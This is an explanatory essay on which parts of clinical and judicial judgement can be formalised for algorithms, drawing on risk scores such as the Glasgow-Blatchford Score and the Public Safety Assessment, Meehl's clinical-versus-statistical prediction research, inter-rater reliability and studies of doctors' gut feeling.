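# Which clinical and judicial judgements can be turned into data for algorithms, and which resist it

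## What does it take to turn a judgement into data?

Clinical judgement is the reasoning a doctor uses to work out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it, and judicial judgement is the reasoning a judge uses to apply the law to a particular case. For decades researchers have tried to hand parts of both over to formulas (called "actuarial" or "mechanical" methods in older literature). A formula in this sense is a fixed procedure that combines recorded facts about a case into a result. It can be anything from a sum of points on a card to a trained machine-learning model. Emergency departments use them to help decide who needs a bed, and many American courts consult one before releasing someone awaiting trial.

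A formula can only use what someone has formalised. To formalise a judgement, or one of its inputs, is to state it so that different people, or a machine, would record and apply it in the same way. A blood pressure reading easily meets this standard, but the impression that a patient looks worse than her measurements suggest does not, and neither does the view that an offender's remorse deserves two months off his sentence. These two fail for different reasons, which can be seen by dividing a decision into its parts.

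### Four steps in a decision

A judgement involves four steps: observing something about the case, coding the observation by giving it a category or a number, combining the codes into one overall assessment, and choosing an action. A doctor may go through all four in a few seconds without noticing the separate steps, but an institution can formalise any one of them and leave the others alone. For example, a laboratory analyser formalises the observation of a blood count while leaving the doctor free to interpret the result.

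Australian courts have refused to formalise how judges combine the factors in a sentencing decision. *Sentencing* (Bagaric, 2015) describes the method that the High Court of Australia requires, known as "instinctive synthesis". The judge identifies every factor that bears on the sentence, discusses its significance, and only then arrives at a figure. The judge may not give the factors numerical weights and add and subtract them. The record therefore shows the factors but not how the judge combined them. In the two risk scores below, by contrast, the combining is plain arithmetic and the difficulties lie elsewhere.

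### The Glasgow-Blatchford Score

Blatchford and colleagues published this score in 2000 to help doctors judge which patients with upper gut bleeding need hospital treatment. According to *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, they derived it from 1,748 patients. Four of its nine inputs are measurements: blood urea nitrogen (a waste product in the blood), haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse. Another four are yes-or-no questions about black, tarry stool (melena), fainting (syncope), liver disease and heart failure. The ninth, the patient's sex, earns no points and only determines which haemoglobin scale applies.

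In this invented example, a woman has vomited blood once and otherwise feels well. The point values are those given to American gastroenterologists in *ACG Clinical Guideline* (Laine, Barkun and colleagues, 2021).

| Input | Points | Her value | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 18.2 to <22.4: 2; 22.4 to <28: 3; 28 to <70: 4; 70 or more: 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | Women, 10 to <12: 1. Men, 12 to <13: 1; 10 to <12: 3. Both, under 10: 6 | 11.4 | 1 |
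| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 100–109: 1; 90–99: 2; under 90: 3 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 100 or more: 1 | 84 | 0 |
| Melena | 1 | No | 0 |
| Syncope | 2 | No | 0 |
| Liver disease | 2 | No | 0 |
| Heart failure | 2 | No | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 23 | | 1 |

A man with the same blood results would score 3.

Laine and colleagues suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 go home and return as outpatients. The same college set the threshold at 0 in 2012, and NICE, the body that writes guidance for the health service in England, asks doctors to consider early discharge only at 0. The first three steps are the same in both countries, so the woman scores 1 in either. The action step differs, and only the current American guideline suggests sending her home.

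The American panel also relied on more than data to choose its cut-off. It had to decide how many patients in need of care a rule may miss, and settled on about one in a hundred. In the guideline's illustration, 250 patients arrive, of whom 100 will need treatment in hospital or die. A cut-off of 1 keeps 99 of those 100 in hospital and correctly sends home 50 of the other 150. A stricter cut-off would send fewer home. Laine and colleagues add that the threshold should depend on what patient and doctor prefer, and that decisions should take account of age, other illnesses, reliability, social support and access to care after discharge, most of which the score does not include.

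Suppose the woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Her score is still 1, because the score has no field for such drugs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, a study of what emergency doctors know beyond the score, that blood thinners raise the risk of severe bleeding and that a patient's electronic record may not mention them, for instance if she has seldom seen a doctor. A physician can find out by asking her. This omission doesn't necessarily make the score misleading. *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants*, a review of such patients, keeps the cut-off of 1, but as one consideration alongside the patient's clinical condition and other findings.

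The score's second weakness is in its coding. Its original publication did not define "liver disease" or "heart failure", as Laine and colleagues note. Either one adds 2 points, enough to take a patient from 0 past even the American threshold, so two careful doctors who understand "liver disease" differently can send the same patient to different places. A later study supplied definitions (a known history, or clinical evidence backed by laboratory tests or a heart scan). The modified version in *Evaluation of scoring systems without endoscopic findings for predicting outcomes* avoids the problem by keeping the four measurements and dropping all four yes-or-no questions.

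### The Public Safety Assessment

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge must soon decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013, estimates for the judge how likely the person is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offence. Its developers assembled 1.5 million case records. They could use about half, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the data had gaps. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* reports that they tested hundreds of candidate factors and kept nine. All nine concern age, the current charge, criminal record or past court attendance. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial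 Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020); the two rows in italics are combinations of other factors.

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest 22 or under | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2 |
| *Current violent offence, aged 20 or under* | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
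| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| *Prior conviction of either kind* | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions (one or two / three or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years (one / two or more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the third to a yes-or-no flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits calculating the results by hand, to avoid error, and prohibits merging the three into one. A merged score would require a judgement of how much a missed hearing matters relative to a violent arrest, which court records can hardly provide.

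The Glasgow-Blatchford Score left two terms undefined, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) runs to some twenty pages and is meant to leave nothing to the coder's judgement. Staff scoring the PSA may use only administrative records, never what the person tells them. The manual also covers awkward cases in detail. A man of 40 whose only earlier case was dismissed, and who missed one hearing in it last year, gets 2 points, which convert to a 3 on the six-point scale for missing court. Without the missed hearing he would get a 1. The hearing does not count if records confirm that he was in jail that day, but it does if he merely says in an interview that he was in hospital and physically unable to come. If two separate cases against him were listed before the same judge at the same hour, his one absence counts twice and his scaled score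 is 4.

Rules like these are meant to make coders agree, but they leave out relevant facts. The organisation knows this, and its manual allows staff to tell the judge about the hospital stay. The judge also hears much that coders don't enter. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists the strength of the evidence, family ties, employment, housing, mental health and drug use. The PSA produces scores, but each locality writes its own table matching them to conditions of release, and the judge remains free to depart from it.

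### Inputs, targets and calibration

A formula's inputs, or features, are the recorded facts it receives. Its target is the recorded outcome its makers built it to predict. For the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, the target was the need for a transfusion, endoscopic treatment or surgery. Targets need coding as much as inputs do. Under the PSA, a person "fails to appear" only if the court responded to the absence with a warrant, a summons or something similar. The PSA's second target is arrest, which is at best a stand-in for crime, because some offenders escape arrest and some of those arrested are innocent. Researchers use the term "proxy target" for a recorded outcome that takes the place of the one that matters.

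A formula is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among people given a 20% chance of missing court, about 20 in 100 should miss it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends that localities check this against their own released defendants. The check is worth making, but it can't show whether the formula omits something important. If 200 of 1,000 people with the same score miss a hearing, a formula that gave them all a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated for that group. Yet 100 of them may have no transport and miss court 65% of the time, while the other 900 miss it 15% of the time (65 and 135 people). A judge who knows which defendants have no transport has information that the formula lacks.

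### Tacit knowledge and open texture

Two easily confused ideas from philosophy explain much of what resists coding. The first is tacit knowledge, which an expert can use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the term popular, and his stock example is that people can pick out an acquaintance's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they recognised it by. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, takes a harder case from the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed physicists as they tried to copy a new type of laser that already worked in other laboratories. Nobody managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had spent time with someone who had built one, and they did not know whether they had acquired the skill until they switched the laser on.

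Collins's finding might show only that the instructions were poor, but Thornton goes further. He draws on Wittgenstein to argue that tacit knowledge can't be eliminated, because any explicit guideline leaves open what counts as following it correctly, and a further guideline would have the same gap. The PSA manual somewhat supports him, since its definitions left questions unanswered. But his argument proves less about algorithms than it may seem to. Coders need to agree, which doesn't require every rule to be fully spelled out, and we can test whether they do by having two of them code the same files. Besides, people's inability to put something into words doesn't stop it from being recorded, as when a camera records a face without describing it.

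Open texture is a property of language, especially the language of rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term for the way a general word has clear cases and others that its meaning does not settle. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but competent speakers who can see a bicycle or a child's toy car perfectly well may still disagree about whether it is one. Someone has to decide, because looking more closely will not settle the question. The PSA's makers had the same problem with "violent offence". They define it as causing or attempting physical injury through force against another person, add that offences of recklessness are "usually" not violent, and then have each jurisdiction list the offences that count. The coder can follow the list without judging the disputed cases, because someone has already decided them.

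### Five reasons why a factor is missing

An unrecorded factor is anything relevant to a case that is not among the formula's inputs. It can be missing because:

1. nobody observed it;
2. someone observed it but cannot describe it;
3. people can describe it, but those who rate it disagree;
4. it could be coded, but is too rare or too costly to record;
5. it is a question of value and not of fact.

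When nobody has observed a factor, the human decision-maker has no advantage over the algorithm. The PSA counts a missed hearing even if no record shows that the summons arrived, and the judge may not know either. An emergency doctor deciding on admission has not yet seen the ulcer. Only a new observation would help. The next three reasons differ because a person may have what economists call private information, which the decision-maker can observe but which is unavailable to the formula.

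The second reason comes from tacit knowledge. If a physician senses that a patient is gravely ill but cannot say why, adding a box to the form won't help, though a recording of the patient might preserve what the physician responded to. The third comes partly from open texture and partly from differences in skill and attention. A definition or a list can help raters agree, but they may then agree on something slightly different from what they were meant to judge. Raters may also disagree because there was nothing stable to rate.

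The fourth reason is the simplest and probably covers a great deal. Whether a patient takes a blood thinner is a yes-or-no question, and NICE gives separate treatment instructions for patients on warfarin, so doctors can clearly code the fact and act on it. Verifying a defendant's hospital stay or housing is also possible, but it takes staff and time for each case. The same factor can also fall into different categories for different patients. Warfarin use is private information when the doctor has asked about it, but an unobserved fact when the patient arrives unconscious and alone.

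More observation does not answer questions of value. The High Court of Australia describes the factors in sentencing as often "incommensurable", meaning they share no common measure. With enough records, a statistician can estimate how much a pending charge adds to the chance of a new arrest, because arrests can be counted, but no later event shows how much weight a guilty plea deserved against a victim's injuries. Bagaric accepts that sentencing involves many competing considerations but still wants instinctive synthesis abolished. He cites research in which offenders' attractiveness, social standing and race influenced their penalties, and argues that unstated weights hide such influences. Under the rival "two-step" method, the judge first sets a sentence to suit the gravity of the offence, then adjusts it up or down for stated reasons. A legislature could go further and write the weights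 into a statute for every court to apply uniformly, but it would have to choose them, because past sentences show only what judges did.

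## Once the facts are recorded, does an expert or a formula combine them better?

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared experts with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked which of them, given the same facts, more accurately predicts outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a depressed patient will respond to treatment. His question was only about how to combine the facts.

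A fair comparison must give the expert and the formula the same data, or else the winner may simply have had more information. It must also test the formula on new cases, because a rule tuned to one group of patients will partly reflect coincidences in that group. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points to two further features of Meehl's set-up: the question has a short list of possible answers, and the score is an average over many cases. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still needed a clinician.

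*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl, a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every offender.

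### Collecting facts and combining them

Clinicians often replied to such results that a questionnaire or a criminal record misses what a skilled interviewer notices. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer showed that this reply confuses collecting the facts with combining them. A person or an instrument can collect the facts, and in either case a person or a formula can combine them.

| | An expert combines | A formula combines |
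|---|---|---|
| **An expert supplies the facts** | A parole board discusses its impressions of an interview | A scale adds up psychiatrists' ratings of a patient |
| **A test or record supplies the facts** | A psychologist interprets a questionnaire profile | The Public Safety Assessment |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that formulas combined facts at least as well as experts did, regardless of who or what had collected the facts. He concluded that clinicians could contribute most by recording their judgements in a form that a formula can use.

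Such inputs can be surprisingly subjective. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. As Grove and Meehl describe it, the scale had 30 items, ranging from the duration of the illness to whether a psychiatrist thought the patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral", in Freud's terms. Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve. The hospital's psychiatrists, predicting at a conference before treatment began, were correct for 52% and 49%. A staff meeting also rated the outcomes, which, if anything, probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate.

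### Questionnaires, brain damage and biopsies

The best-known comparison used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on several scales. Lewis Goldberg compared how well 29 judges and various rules could tell psychosis from neurosis using 861 patients' profiles. The judges were right 62% of the time on average. A rule that used only five of the scales was right 70% of the time, more often than even the most accurate judge. The rule adds the scores for lying, paranoia and schizophrenia, subtracts those for hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive anxiety), and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. For example, a patient who scores 50, 65 and 70 on the first three scales and 62 and 68 on the other two gets 55, so he is classified as psychotic.

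Leli and Filskov (1984) gave clinicians the results of intelligence tests and asked them to identify progressive brain dysfunction. A formula derived from earlier cases classified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 63% for inexperienced clinicians and 58% for experienced ones. When the clinicians also saw the formula's results, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have done better by following the formula every time.

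In these two studies the facts came from tests, not from the clinicians' own observations. Hillel Einhorn studied what pathologists could see for themselves. They examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then gave an overall rating of severity. Einhorn used the first 100 cases to derive formulas relating the nine ratings to survival and tested them on the other 93. The pathologists' overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the formulas based on their nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly.

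No formula of the time could have replaced the pathologists at the microscope. They saw and recorded information that mattered, but lost it when they combined their observations in their heads. Experts can therefore be needed to make observations even if they aren't the best at combining them.

The line between supplying facts and combining them is not always sharp. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask whether a doctor's overall impression should count as an input or as an act of combining, and admit that almost every input involves some human processing. In practice, they suggest adding the impression to the formula alongside the other facts and seeing whether it improves the predictions.

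### How often formulas win

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better (roughly 60% right against 50%) in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to a tie. The clinicians' experience made no real difference. Recht reports a similar result from a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Statistical methods did better in 52% of its 48 comparisons and clinicians in 10%, while the two were about equal in 38%.

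If anything, these comparisons favored the clinicians, because in most of the 136 studies they had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The extra information didn't always help them. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview.

Some of the clinicians' wins seem to come from what they observed. In one study that Dawes and his co-authors discuss, a specialist in intensive care predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score based on measurements and medical history. The specialist had examined the patients, and the score left out much of what an examination can show. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether he combined the facts better or just had better facts. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors at predicting which patients would survive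 to leave hospital.

A formula can outperform experts without predicting well. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, interviewers rated prisoners' risk of future crime before the parole board decided, and the board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what the parolees did over the next year (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Much of what determines whether a parolee reoffends, such as which old friends he runs into, happens after the prediction.

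One could object that the interviewers' real skill was in keeping the most dangerous prisoners in prison. Dawes and his co-authors answer that nobody has produced evidence for this. That reply is fair but limited, because the follow-up covered only prisoners whom the board released and so could not have produced such evidence.

For medical diagnosis, the results of a newer synthesis are less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to the threshold each uses for calling a patient ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A rule flags 95 of them along with 400 healthy people, while doctors flag 85 along with 200. The rule misses 10 fewer patients but raises 200 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary test,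 but a simple count of correct answers treats the two errors as equally bad. Many of the older tallies rest on such counts, so they are weaker evidence about diagnosis than about predicting behaviour.

### Why a formula is hard to beat

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will relapse. A formula that predicts relapse for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who predicts relapse for 70 and recovery for 30, but has no real basis for choosing the 30, will be right about 58 times, with 49 correct relapse predictions (70% of 70) and 9 correct recovery predictions (30% of 30). In general, if a share *p* of such patients relapse, and *p* is more than a half, the formula is right in a share *p* of cases and the expert in *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is smaller unless *p* is 1.

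To do better than 70, she would need to know something about these patients that their records don't contain. Otherwise the best anyone can do is predict the most common outcome among people with the same record, which can be found by counting. This argument assumes that the future will resemble the past and that there are enough similar cases to count.

Grove and Meehl argue that averages matter even when a decision concerns one patient, though some clinicians consider them irrelevant to the individual. In their example, someone forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and a revolver holding five, would be foolish not to care which he picked. They concede that choosing the right average is a real difficulty, because the same patient belongs to many groups with different relapse rates, and no simple rule determines which group to use.

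Experts also lose accuracy by being inconsistent. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg returned to his 29 psychologists and fitted an equation to each one's past judgements. The equations were generally more accurate than the psychologists, because an equation applies the same weights every time. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found in a meta-analysis that such models look even more successful after correction for measurement error.

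The exact weights in a formula often matter little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended "improper" formulas, whose weights are not the statistically best ones and may all be equal, as in Burgess's tally. Formulas with carefully fitted weights did better in the meta-analysis, but crude ones work as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Experts often supply the knowledge of which facts to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Burgess got that knowledge from experts before he counted anything.

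### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare fact that the formula leaves out makes its result wrong. There are a great many such facts, and together they could affect many people. Including them all in the formula is hardly practical, since even ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations.

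Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps clinicians much. If a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 800, they are right equally often on those 800, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 200. The clinician therefore finishes ahead only if she is right on more than 100 of the 200 disagreements. Since clinicians seldom finish ahead, Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians who depart from a formula are wrong more often than not. This follows only for studies that the formula won. In a study that ended in a tie, the clinician was right in about half of the disagreements.

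The inference also covers two different kinds of disagreement, as Grove and Meehl recognise. The clinician may have spotted something like a broken leg in only 40 of the 200 cases, and been right in 30 of them. In the other 160 she may have weighed the usual facts inconsistently and been right in 60, which still makes 90 in total. But if she is no longer allowed to act on broken legs, she will follow the formula in those 40 cases and be right in only 10, which lowers her total to 70. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds, and suggested that clinicians should depart from a formula only when the reason is very clear.

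The cast is convincing because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it affects a person's movements. Few facts about patients or defendants are both as easy to verify and as certain in their effect. It is easy to verify that the bleeding patient takes warfarin, but that doesn't settle what will happen to her. It is more a reason to adjust the prediction, and perhaps to add an input, than to discard the score.

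In studies where people can see a formula's answer and change it, they tend to make too many exceptions. Leli and Filskov's clinicians did, and so did baseball fans in an experiment that Dawes and his co-authors describe. The fans had to say which of two players had won an annual award, knowing that the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used this rule less often. On average, both groups did worse than they would have by always picking the player whose team finished higher.

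Exceptions tempt people because a striking fact about one case can look decisive until they see how many other cases share it. Dawes saw this when he helped choose graduate students at the University of Oregon. His department had decided to reject applicants below a certain score automatically. Without telling his colleagues, he passed them any low scorer who seemed to have some special strength. They rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was somebody above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This evidence comes from small experiments and a single department. Field evidence on doctors and judges who override scores comes later.

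### Other exceptions

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl considered other ways an expert might do better than a formula, such as reasoning from a theory about causes. This can work for a situation that no past record covers, if the expert knows the relevant causes, can measure them, and has a theory exact enough to yield a prediction. The broken leg meets these conditions because we understand the mechanics of walking so well, but theories of why people reoffend are far less exact.

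Experts may also recognise complex patterns that a formula misses, such as a facial expression. The 1989 article, like Sawyer, recommends letting the skilled observer report the pattern and leaving its interpretation to the formula. Psychologists do seem to respond to patterns. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of judgements that Meehl had collected, found that equations that account for the scatter in a patient's scores describe the judgements better than plain weighted sums do. But Dawes and his co-authors report that the part of experts' judgement that a weighted sum cannot reproduce has generally been unrelated to accuracy. This exception is also weaker than it was in 1989, because computers can now read far more kinds of data.

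A decision also depends on utilities, the values that the decision-maker attaches to the possible outcomes, like those behind the American panel's cut-off for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Unlike a broken leg, a choice based on these values does not show that the prediction was wrong, so it is not an exception to Meehl's finding.

### Judgements with no outcome to check

All these comparisons need a recorded target. In Einhorn's study the target was how long a patient lived, which nobody disputes. In Goldberg's it was a diagnosis, which is a clinician's judgement, so the study showed only that his rule matched the recorded diagnosis more often than his judges did. If those diagnoses contained a consistent mistake, the rule would have been marked correct for repeating it.

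No recorded outcome can show whether a sentence was just, because that depends partly on values. But the risk of a new offence may bear on the sentence, and Meehl's finding is a good reason to consult a formula when predicting that risk. Someone could also fit an equation to a judge's past sentences, as Goldberg did with psychologists' judgements, and it would probably apply the judge's usual weights more consistently than the judge does. Goldberg could show that his equations were more accurate than the psychologists because he had diagnoses to check them against. If the equation gives four years and the judge gives three, we can't tell from the data whether she made a mistake or saw a good reason for mercy.

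## Which clinical judgements have been coded, and which have not?

Of the information clinicians use, laboratory values such as a white cell count are among the easiest to record, and what a patient hopes to get from treatment is among the hardest.

### Measurements and images

The four measurements in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score need almost no judgement from the person who enters them. Images took longer to reach that point. Einhorn needed pathologists to turn biopsy slides into ratings, but software can now work directly from some kinds of picture, which preserve most of what the expert responds to. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, list among the software's successes detecting diabetic eye disease, classifying skin cancer and detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes.

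Sokol and colleagues doubt that these successes represent medicine as a whole. Each involves a self-contained task, and the software can often ignore the wider context. Doctors also do well at such tasks, with error rates of 1–2% in visual specialties such as dermatology and radiology, compared with about 15% in many other fields.

Sokol and colleagues' main example of a harder problem is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The current international definition for children requires a score of at least 2 for failing organs and a confirmed or suspected infection. No instrument measures whether a doctor suspects an infection, so in practice people who apply the definition count an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered a microbiological test. Since doctors order too many of these tests, Sokol and colleagues expect the definition to label too many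 children as septic.

### Signs that an observer grades

Trained observers can grade a patient's level of consciousness, though no machine can measure it the way one measures a blood count. On the Glasgow Coma Scale, the examiner grades eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then adds the grades. The instructions are specific. If a patient does not obey a request to move, the examiner presses on a fingernail and then, if necessary, squeezes the muscle between neck and shoulder. The examiner gives one grade if the hand rises above the collarbone, a lower one if the elbow bends quickly away from the pressure, and a lower one still if the arm bends slowly across the body.

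Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, tested how well such instructions work at a trauma centre in China. They gave 71 nurses 19 hours of training and required them to pass an exam. Two nurses then graded each of 875 patients independently, no more than five minutes apart. They gave the same total for 65.3% of patients and totals within one point of each other for 89.8%. Movement was the hardest part to grade, with identical grades for 75.1% of patients, compared with about 87% for eyes and for speech.

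Researchers usually report such results as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two nurses each say that 90 of 100 patients have their eyes open, and they agree on 86 patients. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). They therefore beat chance by only 4 patients out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 0.22. If each had said "open" for 50 patients, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 86 agreements would give a kappa of 0.72. *Validation to Brazilian Portuguese of the coma recovery scale-revised* reports a similar result, in which two raters agreed on eye opening for 86.7% of about 30 patients but kappa was 0.26.

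A weighted kappa also gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Zhang's nurses scored 0.96 on this measure, close to the maximum of 1, even though they gave different totals to a third of the patients. A one-point difference may not matter for most of these patients, but it does for a patient next to a cut-off.

Agreement was lower for the patients who most needed an accurate grade. The odds that two nurses gave the same total were about a fifth as high for patients with a brain injury as for those without one, and about a third as high for the severely injured as for others. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients who had recently taken alcohol or sedatives, had dementia, or already had a breathing tube. Speech can't be graded in a patient with a breathing tube. This is one reason Fischer, Rüegg and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-rater reliability of the Full Outline of UnResponsiveness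 score*, examined a newer coma scale that doesn't grade speech.

Observers can also grade less dramatic signs. Frailty shows partly in how a person moves. In *Development and inter-rater reliability of a simple prehospital mobility score*, pairs of paramedics graded the mobility of 251 emergency patients, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.84. Scales like these turn a perception into data by telling observers exactly what to look at, so someone must already know which signs matter.

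### The impression that a child is ill

Doctors sometimes feel that a child is seriously ill without being able to say why. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this feeling adds anything to an ordinary examination. It used records of 3,890 children whom general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders had seen with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether he or she had an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even if unsure why. A panel that did not know these answers later identified 21 children who had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

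Of the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious on examination, six turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt that something was wrong, or was unsure | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

A likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears in people with a disease and in people without it. Here doctors had the feeling about 2 of the 6 seriously ill children (33.3%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), which gives a ratio of 25.5. A child's chance of serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23 if the doctor had the feeling. Acting on it every time could have caught two of the six missed cases, but would also have raised 44 false alarms.

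That is a strong result, but it depends on two children. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82 for the likelihood ratio and from 4% to 100% for the share of missed cases caught.

Later results are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* covers 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections in England. Doctors who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling did not predict which children would return in a worse state. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* also reports that a clinician's feeling that a child was seriously ill predicted little, especially when the clinician was a junior doctor, although feeling reassured did help identify children without a serious bacterial infection.

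These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Flemish study tested whether a gut feeling adds anything to the doctor's own verdict, while the English study tested whether it adds anything to a list of symptoms and signs. If a doctor sees that a child is pale and breathing fast but gives these signs too little weight, her gut feeling could add to her verdict without adding to a formula that already counts them. The studies also differed in their patients and outcomes, so this is only one possible explanation.

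In Flanders, the recorded features, which included drowsiness, not laughing, changed breathing and weight loss, explained about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The rest could reflect things the doctors perceived that were not on the form, or differences between doctors that had nothing to do with the child. More experienced doctors reported gut feelings less often, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn what triggers the feeling and start to treat those triggers as part of the ordinary examination. If so, some of this knowledge stops being tacit once doctors work out what they have been noticing.

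A doctor can easily record the impression with one tick and no explanation, but formalising it also requires different doctors to have the same impression about the same children. The researchers call for studies of how much doctors vary.

### Concern that shows in what staff do

If a doctor's concern changes what she does, the medical record may show it without anyone asking her. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used data on 272 kinds of laboratory test and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each kind of test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and how long it had been since the last such test. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 kinds of test for which either was useful.

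White cell counts show how this can happen. Among patients with a normal result at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. At 4 p.m., 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is sick. Patients tested at that hour are also more likely to be in hospital already, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

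Doctors do not always order a test because they are concerned about a patient. They order cholesterol tests at routine check-ups, and patients who had one survived more often than others. Agniel and colleagues also kept their models deliberately simple, using only age, sex, race and a single type of test, so the timing of a test might add less to a model that included diagnoses and drugs.

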